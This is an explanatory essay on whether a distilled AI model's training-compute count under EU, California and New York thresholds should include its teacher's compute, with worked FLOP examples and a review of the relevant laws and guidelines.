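# Whether a distilled AI model should carry its teacher's training compute under regulatory thresholds

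## Distillation, training compute and the thresholds in law

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and the aim is to give it as much of the teacher's ability as possible. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, traces the idea to 2006 work by Bucilua and colleagues, who trained small classifiers on data generated by large models.

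Distillation matters to regulators because several laws impose duties on AI models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A student can gain much of its teacher's ability while its own training compute stays far below the legal threshold. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to count the teacher's training compute in the student's total. For a realistic pair of models, counting it makes the total more than 700 times larger.

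### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. In ordinary training, the developer feeds in real text and adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that token's probability.

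Distillation on logits keeps this procedure and changes the target. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, write the loss at a single position in essentially this form:

loss = − Σₖ q(k) · log p(k)

Here k runs over every token in the vocabulary, q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, and p(k) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's for every token. Ordinary training is the special case in which q is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others.

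Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might assign a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.08 to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". Ordinary training rewards the student for "Canberra" and treats the other two as equally wrong. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible answer than "Tuesday". *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave the method its name, uses an example from image classification. A good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The paper argues that these ratios among wrong answers show how the teacher generalises, and that a student trained on them can often learn from much less data than the teacher needed.

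Developers often mix the distillation loss with the ordinary one. Hinton and colleagues also flattened the teacher's probabilities with a setting called temperature, so that very small probabilities would carry more weight. Google used the plain one-line loss for smaller models in its Gemma 2 family, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). Every variant needs the teacher's logits or probabilities for each token of the student's training text, so in practice the developer must own the teacher or have a copy of its weights.

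### Training on text the teacher has written

Kim and Rush also described a simpler method. They worked on machine translation and wanted the student to imitate whole sentences, whereas the one-line loss works word by word. The exact loss for whole sentences would be a sum over every sentence the teacher could write, which is far too many to compute, so they replaced the sum with one sentence to which the teacher gives a high probability. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that sentence, which is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's output in place of human text. The developer therefore trains a teacher, runs it on a set of inputs, and trains the student on the outputs in the usual way.

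Developers of chat models now do the same with prompts and answers. In a well-known case from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 samples prepared with the help of its reasoning model R1. The six models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the whole distillation run took two to three passes over the data.

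Anyone who can send prompts to the teacher and save its answers can build a training set this way, without the teacher's developer sharing weights or logits, or even knowing. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical reality with proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude, which outsiders can reach only through an API, a paid interface that returns generated text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same observation about frontier models in general, and lists as a drawback that text alone omits the information in the teacher's probabilities for the words it did not choose.

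The meaning of "distillation" is not settled. Engineers commonly use the word for training on either a teacher's logits or the text it generates. The research group Epoch AI, in an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, uses "knowledge distillation" only for training on logits and classes generated text as "synthetic data". The difference matters to legislators because it may determine whether a clause about distillation covers a student trained on a few hundred thousand saved answers.

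### Estimating training compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a measure of speed. Almost all the work in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by the model's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and adding up the results. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token.

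Training costs more because every forward pass through the model needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward one. Two plus four makes six:

- training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- running ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

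The approximation is close at large scale. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. The formula leaves out the extra computation required by very long texts and by small models with long inputs.

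A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Across the models that Erben and colleagues compared, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. Errors of this size can matter for a model very close to a threshold, but they are small compared with the effect of including or excluding a teacher's compute.

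### The legal thresholds

The European Union has two relevant thresholds for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The lower one is 10^23 FLOP. Above it, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text, and its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The figure is only a guide, because some models above it are not general-purpose and some below it are. Developers typically use this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

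The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, comes from the EU AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is as capable as the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may try to rebut the presumption but must supply the evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

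The American figure is ten times higher again. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It requires frontier developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopted California's figure. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that the heavier reporting duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

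Erben and colleagues give four reasons for basing thresholds on training compute, even though the concern is what a model can do. Compute has tracked capability reasonably well, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and it rises with cost, so a threshold applies to the companies with the most money. California's legislators relied on the last reason. According to a statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, companies training at 10^26 FLOP are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models. The Commission gives a more practical reason for its lower threshold, which is that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that providers can calculate fairly easily.

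Nobody involved treats the proxy as exact. The Commission calls it imperfect and may adjust the 10^25 figure. Erben and colleagues recommended raising that figure to 10^26 because they thought the lower threshold would capture too many models. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Distillation weakens the first of the four reasons in particular. A student's ability depends partly on operations in another developer's training run, or in an earlier run by the same company, and a count of the student's run alone will miss them.

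### Three amounts of compute and three ways to add them

Epoch AI separates the compute behind a distilled model into three amounts. With the formulas for training and running a model, each has a simple estimate:

- The student's own training: 6 × student parameters × student training tokens. If the developer started from an existing base model, as DeepSeek did, the training of that base model belongs here too.
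- The teacher's inference: 2 × teacher parameters × the tokens that the teacher processes for the student's benefit. This covers computing logits over existing text as well as writing new text.
- The teacher's training: 6 × teacher parameters × teacher training tokens.

The three counting rules differ in which compute they include in the student's total. The **own-training rule** counts only the compute used to train the student. The **teacher-inference rule** adds the compute used for the teacher's inference, and the **full-inheritance rule** also adds the compute used to train the teacher.

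Engineers also have to decide whether to count the teacher's compute when they budget for a project. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute for distillation as the student's training plus two optional terms, one for producing the teacher's logits and one for training the teacher, each with a coefficient between 0 and 1. A company that already has a teacher in service sets the teacher-training coefficient to 0, because that compute has already been used. A company that builds a teacher for a single student sets it to 1. If a company stores the logits and reuses them for many students, each student's share of the inference compute also approaches zero. A legal threshold, unlike a project budget, needs the coefficients fixed in advance for companies in all of these positions.

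Suppose a developer has a dense teacher (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The developer then trains a student with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, using the teacher's logits on every token. The student's own training takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The teacher's inference over the same tokens takes 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

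| Rule | Amounts added | Student's count (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-training | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^22 | No |
| Teacher-inference | 4.8 × 10^22 + 8 × 10^23 | about 8.5 × 10^23 | No |
| Full-inheritance | 4.8 × 10^22 + 8 × 10^23 + 3.6 × 10^25 | about 3.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

Only the full-inheritance rule puts the student over the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and by a wide margin. None of the three rules makes it a frontier model in California or New York, because the teacher's own training compute is below 10^26. The lower EU threshold of 10^23 lies between the first two rows, but this has limited effect because the Commission's guidelines count toward that threshold only operations that directly update the model's own parameters.

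The teacher's inference here takes nearly 17 times as much compute as the student's training. Under the formulas, when the teacher processes every token the student trains on, its inference takes more compute than the student's training if the teacher has over three times as many parameters, and this teacher has fifty times as many. The ratio can be much lower when the teacher writes only part of the data. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The ratio can also be higher if the developer has the teacher write many answers and discards most of them.

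The rules also give different results as the student trains for longer. Under the own-training rule, this student would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, over thirteen times as many as its teacher was trained on. Under the teacher-inference rule, it would need nearly 12 trillion, a long training run for such a small model, but not an absurd one. Under the full-inheritance rule, it exceeds the threshold from the first token, however little it has learned, because its teacher's training alone used more than 10^25 FLOP.

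A legislature can get a similar result by covering a student because the law covers its teacher, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. New York's act as first signed covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The fourth answer is to attribute none of the teacher's compute to the student and to assess the student, or the company that developed it, directly. Unlike under the own-training rule, a low compute count would not by itself exempt the student. The EU already does a version of this alongside its thresholds, since the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers suggest going further by supplementing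 compute figures with capability evaluations and applying rules to whole organisations, so that less depends on which operations are counted towards which model.

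## The case for giving the student the teacher's full compute

Supporters of full inheritance argue that a distilled model's compute count reflects its ability only if it includes the teacher's training. Under the own-training rule, the 8-billion-parameter student in the worked example gets the same count as a same-sized model trained on as many tokens of ordinary text, even if the student is much more capable.

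If a law bases duties on a model's training compute, developers have a reason to keep the counted compute low. A company could train a large teacher, keep it in-house and release only the student. Under the full-inheritance rule, it would gain nothing by this, because the student's count would include all of the teacher's compute plus its own.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) describe a "distillation loophole," in which a developer trains a student cheaply on a teacher's outputs and leaves the teacher's training out of the accounts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million omits the cost of training R1, one of its teachers. They find the same omission in the accounting advice of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and argue that standards with this loophole may achieve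 little.

### What Casper and colleagues would count

The paper proposes seven accounting principles. The first is to count all the money and compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, whether or not each operation was strictly necessary. For instance, some training methods switch off parts of the network at random, but the hardware still performs the resulting multiplications by zero, so those count. Work far removed from the final training run also counts, including preparing a dataset and training a teacher.

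A second principle limits the first by letting developers leave out the compute behind resources that already existed and that anyone can get for free, such as a model with published weights. Casper and colleagues give two reasons. Records of how open models and datasets were made are often inconsistent, so compute totals that included them would be unreliable. Open resources also set a "zero-effort capability floor", meaning that anyone can already have what an open model offers without training anything.

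This exemption has a large effect on the worked example, whose teacher is about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. If a company other than the teacher's developer trains the student, the teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute are not counted. The company still counts the compute it spends running the teacher, so the student's total is about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as under the teacher-inference rule. Having an open teacher does not make the student less capable, so the exemption makes sense only if the aim is to regulate what a developer adds to abilities that are already publicly available.

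The exemption could also create a loophole. A developer could publish a half-finished model, declare it an open resource and build on it without counting its compute. The paper suggests that regulators still count anything the developer released openly in, say, the six months before work on the new model began. It also treats companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that partners cannot split the work. Under a six-month limit, a developer that published its teacher five months before starting on the student would have to count 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 8.5 × 10^23 if it waited until the seventh month to start. A company could therefore avoid the rule by waiting, although six months is a long delay in this industry.

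When exact figures are unavailable, the paper allows reasonable estimates, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset with no market price. One of its examples is a developer that queries another company's closed model and does not know how much compute the answers took. The developer would explain each estimate in an itemised report that a regulator could audit, and regulators could publish approved methods and margins of error.

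That example leaves unclear whether the proposal counts the training compute of a closed teacher owned by another developer. It seems to, because the paper exempts only open resources. But the paper also limits the count to what the developer "directly incurs" through its activities, purchases and partnerships, and the estimate in its example covers the compute spent answering queries. On this narrower reading, a student's total includes its teacher's training compute only if the student's developer, or a formal partner, trained the teacher.

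### The European consultation draft

Casper and colleagues write that they agree with the European Commission in counting teacher models used for distillation, and they cite the draft guidelines on which the Commission consulted in spring 2025. But the Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* mentions neither distillation nor teacher models.

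The draft builds on a recital of the AI Act that lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning as activities whose compute counts. It limits the count to activities that are part of training or "directly feeding into the training of the model (for example synthetic data generation)". It excludes work done before the main pre-training run, such as research, prototypes and small test runs. Text written by a teacher is synthetic data, so the compute used to write it counts toward the student's total. The teacher's own training is on neither list. A lawyer might argue that a teacher built for a single student feeds directly into that student's training. That argument is much weaker for a teacher that the company had already trained as a separate product.

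The draft does require full inheritance when a developer builds a model by combining smaller ones or starts from existing parameters. In those cases, "the training compute used to train the original models should be included". Suppose the developer in the worked example made its student by cutting down the teacher's network and then training what remained on the teacher's outputs. The count would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead started from random parameters and used the same outputs, the count would be about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft treats the two students differently because only one reuses the teacher's weights, but a supporter of the full-inheritance rule would object that they might end up equally capable.

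The Commission described the draft as a working document that did not bind it, and replaced it with final guidelines in July 2025.

### New York's distillation clause

New York went further than the Commission's draft and put distillation into a statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set out two ways for a model to become a frontier model. Paragraph (a) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Paragraph (b) covered a distilled model that met all of these conditions:

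- The teacher was a frontier model under paragraph (a).
- The developer used the teacher, or its output, to train a smaller model by a supervised learning technique.
- The smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one.
- The compute cost of the smaller model was more than $5 million.

This is status inheritance, which passes on the teacher's legal status without adding compute. The words "or the output" also covered students trained on saved text as well as those trained on logits, whereas engineers' use of "distillation" leaves open whether both count.

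The capability condition would have been harder to apply. A regulator would have had to test both models and decide how similar they had to be, whereas a compute threshold is attractive partly because it can be applied without testing. A student that matched its teacher in biology but lagged everywhere else might have fallen outside the definition, despite having the ability that worried legislators most.

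Before the vote, the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek. He said that without it, the law would cover the companies that first trained very large models but not those, especially overseas, that distilled them and introduced similar risks. Bores accepted that the clause would have missed the DeepSeek model that prompted it, because he believed that its teacher, OpenAI's o1, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, but he had later models of the same kind in mind.

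The $5 million floor was high. Paragraph (a) paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, and at that ratio $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To use that much, a student with 8 billion parameters would have to train on roughly 100 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion on about 12 trillion. For comparison, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, mentioned a project in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples for about $25. The Act also defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run only, so a developer that had the teacher write its training data beforehand could argue that the teacher's inference did not count towards the $5 million.

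An earlier print of the bill had no such floor in its definition of a distilled model. A reader commenting on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 analysis of the bill pointed out that an intern at a company already large enough for the law to apply might have spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling a huge open model, and the result would have counted as a frontier model. Mowshowitz estimated that, as of mid-2025, probably no distillation had cost more than $5 million, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. His estimate is weak evidence because it came from a chatbot, OpenAI's o3-pro, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

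The floor was also one of two financial tests. The Act's duties fell on a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Bores noted that a company could reach $100 million with one very large model, about twenty distillations at $5 million each, or a mixture. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, overlooks the spending test when it describes a "knowledge distillation trap" for a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation. Such a startup would have owned a frontier model, but it could not have spent $100 million on training, so the Act would have given it no duties. The same test weakens Bores's argument, because a newcomer with one cheap and excellent distilled model would also have been exempt.

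Paragraph (b) did not normally cover a student of a student. It required the teacher to be "a frontier model as defined in paragraph (a)", and a distilled model normally became a frontier model only under paragraph (b). Suppose a developer distilled a frontier model into an intermediate model and then distilled that into a final one at a cost of $6 million. The final model would not have been a frontier model, although one distilled directly from the original at the same cost could have been. The extra step would have required another training run, and it would have worked only if the developer kept the original teacher's output out of the final model's training data. A company facing fines of up to $10 million for a first violation might have found that worthwhile.

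### The removal of the clause

The clause was apparently in force for eight days. Hochul signed the original Act on condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, as New York governors can do. The Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law, and she signed the amending act on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the whole article with a new one that has a later effective date and a definition of a frontier model that does not mention distillation.

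Hochul's stated reasons were general. Her approval message objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). The amendments met her concerns by bringing the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending act opens with ten legislative findings on transparency, incident reporting and catastrophic risk, none of which mentions distillation.

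Press and legal accounts give no more specific reason. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the final version leaves out distilled models but does not explain why. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the fullest account of the negotiations, reports that Hochul opened with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53 and that the sponsors then bargained some of their own provisions back in. Its list of what they failed to recover includes the ban on releasing unsafe models and the use of compute spending, rather than revenue, to decide which companies the law covers. It does not list the distillation clause.

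The clause most likely disappeared because California's text had nothing like it and the sponsors used their bargaining power elsewhere. If so, its removal is poor evidence that New York's legislators considered compute inheritance and rejected it. The change still undoes much of what Bores wanted. City & State points out that the spending test would have reached Chinese developers with little revenue, and the distillation clause was aimed at the same developers.

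Some legal commentary still presents the distillation clause as current law. A note in the National Law Review describes the $500 million revenue test from the amendments, but also says that frontier models include those produced by knowledge distillation, a provision the amendments removed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new definition correctly, but lists only the revenue test, the lower penalties and the later date as changes. A reader who knew the original Act could conclude that the distillation clause had survived.

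### Forms of inheritance

A legislature that wanted to revive the idea could choose among four designs. The simplest is the full-inheritance rule, which **adds all of the teacher's training compute** to the student's. A milder version **counts whichever is larger**, the teacher's training compute or all the compute used for the student. A third **divides the teacher's training compute equally among its students**. Under the fourth, the student **inherits the teacher's regulatory status if it exceeds a set floor**, as in New York.

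The Commission's consultation draft includes a similar floor in its rules for companies that modify someone else's model. A company that modified a model with systemic risk would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the modification used more than a third of the threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the results of applying the four designs to the worked example at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, assuming four students for the third design and the Commission's floor for the fourth.

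| Form of inheritance | Calculation (FLOP) | Result | Student covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 4.8 × 10^22 + 8 × 10^23 + 3.6 × 10^25 | about 3.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Larger of two counts | 3.6 × 10^25 against 8.5 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Share among four students | 3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 4, plus 8.5 × 10^23 | about 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Status with a floor | 4.8 × 10^22 against a floor of 3 × 10^24 | below the floor | No |

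Adding the teacher's compute to the student's gives a different result from taking the larger of the two only when neither passes the threshold alone. For example, if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and training took 8 × 10^24 for the teacher and a further 4 × 10^24 for the student, the sum of 1.2 × 10^25 passes but the larger figure of 8 × 10^24 does not. The larger figure is a good guide to the student's ability if the student only approached its teacher's level, but there is a reason to add the two if it also learned a good deal from other data, because its ability then has two sources.

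Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is the weakest of the four designs. As a legal rule, it rewards a developer for training more students, though it makes sense in a project budget. With three students, each one in the example would carry about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would cover all of them. Training a fourth would put all four below the threshold without making the first three any less capable. A regulator would also have to revise the compute assigned to models already on sale each time the developer trained another student.

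Status inheritance avoids these calculations, but whether it covers a student depends almost entirely on the floor. With no floor, the law would cover the student in the example because its teacher is over the threshold. The student would have to use more than sixty times as much compute to be covered under the Commission's floor.

California considered a rule of this type before New York did. According to Casper and colleagues, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a main threshold for new models and a secondary one for further development of models it already covered. They see the appeal of a secondary threshold, since modest extra training can substantially change a very capable model, but they make no recommendation about it. The precedent fits fine-tuning better than distillation, because distillation trains a new student on the teacher's answers rather than developing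 the teacher further.

### Many students, tiny students and long chains

Regulators apply a threshold to one model at a time, and each student benefited from the whole teacher, so each student's total can include all of the teacher's compute. The own-training rule already treats base models this way. If a company fine-tunes one base model into ten products, each product's count includes the base model's training. Opponents of inheritance can object that the full sum counts the same work many times. If a company distils one teacher into ten students, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP enters ten separate totals, although the chips performed those operations once. This would be a serious mistake in an inventory of national energy use, where someone adds the totals together, but applying a threshold doesn't involve adding them.

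The comparison between a teacher and a base model is imperfect, because a fine-tuned model starts with all of the base model's weights, while a student receives only what its training examples convey. Counting all of the teacher's compute is therefore fair to the extent that the student acquires the teacher's ability, which has to be measured by experiment.

Real double counting can still happen within one student's lineage. If the teacher in the example trained two students and those two together taught a third, adding both students' totals would count the original teacher's compute twice and give the third student more than 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Listing every training run in the lineage and counting each once avoids this.

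A developer with many similar models would also have to pay for compliance many times over. Casper and colleagues concede that it may be impractical to impose overlapping requirements on models that barely differ, and suggest that legislators might regulate developers or families of models instead. The Commission's draft would have partly addressed the problem by letting a provider write one copyright policy for all its models, but it would still have required a separate risk assessment for each distinct model.

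Counting the teacher's full compute is harder to defend for very small students. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter teacher to train a text-correction model for phones, with 100 million parameters and 1 billion tokens of training data. The student's own training takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, but adding the teacher's compute brings the total to more than 3.6 × 10^25, which clearly doesn't reflect what the student can do. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, raised a related concern about the RAISE Act in a letter to New York's legislative leaders. It warned that obligations on AI "derived from frontier models" might lead large developers to restrict their open releases, and that startups would lose models they depend on. It also called compute a bad proxy for risk because small, efficient models already compete with the largest. Defenders of inheritance can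 cite that point too, as a reason not to judge a small model by its own compute alone.

Supporters have three ways to exclude the phone model. A legislature can set a floor, require the student to resemble its teacher in ability, or apply the rule only to general-purpose models, as the EU's thresholds do. The third is the easiest to apply, because it excludes narrow tools without anyone measuring how much they learned. It doesn't exclude small chatbots, which are general-purpose, and a floor for those is hard to set. Some of the distillations that most worry supporters of inheritance use a few hundred thousand saved answers and cost very little. A floor low enough to cover those would also cover hobbyists and university laboratories, unless the law added a test of the developer's size, as New York's did.

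The last objection is that chains of teachers have no natural end. The compute total hardly grows along a chain. If the 8-billion-parameter student taught a 1-billion-parameter model over another trillion tokens, the new training and inference would add about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1 percent of the inherited total. But the total never falls, so a tenth-generation student would still carry the first teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, however little of that teacher's ability had survived. New York chose to stop after one generation, which is simple but gives developers a reason to add an intermediate model. A legislature could instead follow the chain further and let developers rebut the result with test scores, as the EU already allows for models above its threshold.

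Distillation chains also include data that nobody selected as a teacher's output. Text collected from the web now includes a great deal of chatbot writing, and a developer cannot find out which models produced it. Regulators could exclude this text under the exemption for open resources if they treat freely available web pages as an open resource. A student would then inherit compute only from teachers whose outputs its developer collected on purpose, and the developer could name those teachers in the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose.

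## The case for counting only the teacher's work on the student's data

The European Commission's final guidelines of July 2025 take a middle course. For the 10^25 threshold, they adopt the teacher-inference rule, with some exceptions.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on this interpretation.

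### How the guidelines arrive at the rule

The Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph that the consultation draft also relied on, includes in that total the compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as synthetic data generation.

The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. On its own, this rule would count nearly all of a teacher's training compute toward its student, because that training contributes to what the student can do, but two narrower provisions prevent this.

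If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it counts the forward passes that generated the data, including passes for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, but counts the passes for all 100 because it needed all of them to find those ten.

The other is a list of compute that providers need not count. It includes compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation" (the teachers) and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. It also includes compute used for safety testing and for research that contributed only what the engineers learned from it.

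Neither provision mentions logits. A teacher that computes probabilities over existing text generates no new text, so a provider could argue that the synthetic-data provision does not apply. The general rule would still apply, because those forward passes contribute to the student's ability and the exemption covers only the teacher's training. The student in the worked example therefore has a count of about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, whether its teacher supplied logits for a trillion tokens or generated a trillion tokens of private text.

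The narrower definition used for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP counts only the compute used to update the model's own parameters. It excludes the teacher's forward passes, so the student's count falls to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The same model has one training-compute figure for deciding whether it is general-purpose and another, nearly 18 times larger, for deciding whether it poses systemic risk. At the lower threshold, the EU in effect applies the own-training rule to distillation.

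### Why the teacher's inference counts and its training does not

The guidelines give no reason for exempting the teacher's training, but Recital 111 suggests one. It refers to activities intended to improve "the model", meaning the model under assessment. A company that trains a large model as a product is trying to improve that product, even if it later uses it as a teacher. This argument fails for a teacher built only for distillation, but the exemption covers such teachers too. A court that gave more weight to the recital than to the guidelines could decide that the compute used to train such a teacher counts.

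The Joint Research Centre study offers fuller reasons. It is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position, although the Centre's expert panel, which produced the study, also commented on the guidelines. Erben and colleagues would start by including all compute that contributes directly to updates of the final model's parameters. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
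- Does it create inputs specific to that model, which depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. Otherwise, it resembles preparing a dataset that other developers could reuse, and the study would leave it out.

Erben and colleagues test this on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP needed to learn from that move. They count the search because the positions it produced suited the program's current level of play and would have been much less useful to a different program. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. The example supports counting inference whenever a model learns from model-generated material,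 since most of the compute may then be used outside the updates.

The study's other case is closer to distillation. The Allen Institute for AI used direct preference optimisation to make its Tülu 405B model favour better answers. It collected answers from Tülu and from a pool of outside models, had another capable model grade them, and paired useful answers with less useful ones. A frozen copy of Tülu then computed the probability of each answer, and the training run used those probabilities. The study would exclude the work of producing the answers, grades and pairs, because any developer could reuse them, but it would count the frozen copy's work, because the probabilities are useless for training a different model.

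The frozen copy's work and the training together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than Tülu's original training. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this gain marginal but warn that methods using similarly little compute can greatly improve particular abilities. They would normally let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about a specific operation. The Commission did not adopt such an allowance.

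For distillation, the study recommends counting only the inference of a frozen teacher. It would count the training of both models only when they depend on each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one model produces content such as images and the other learns to spot them as fakes. For reusable text, it advises against counting even the teacher's inference, though it concedes that recital 111 suggests counting it.

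| Compute | Commission's guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | Advice of Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of a frozen teacher | Does not count | Does not count |
| Teacher's logits on the student's text | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Private text written by the teacher | Counts, with discarded samples | Does not count if others could reuse it |
| Public text written by the teacher | Does not count | Does not count |
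| Weights of several existing models, used as a starting point | All the models' training counts | Only the largest model's training counts |

The study's distinction between logits and text is hard to defend by the study's own test. A frozen teacher's logits over a fixed set of documents do not depend on the student's current state, so a company can store them and train many students on them. Busbridge and colleagues assume this when they spread the compute over several students. The study lists the treatment of distillation among its unsolved problems. The Commission's rule is more consistent because it counts the teacher's inference for both logits and text.

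Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably measure how much of a teacher's training compute contributes to better training data. Even if someone measured the student's improvement, they add, there would be no accepted way to convert it into FLOP. Developers may also keep the teacher's training compute secret. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, and the developers of many of them have not disclosed their compute.

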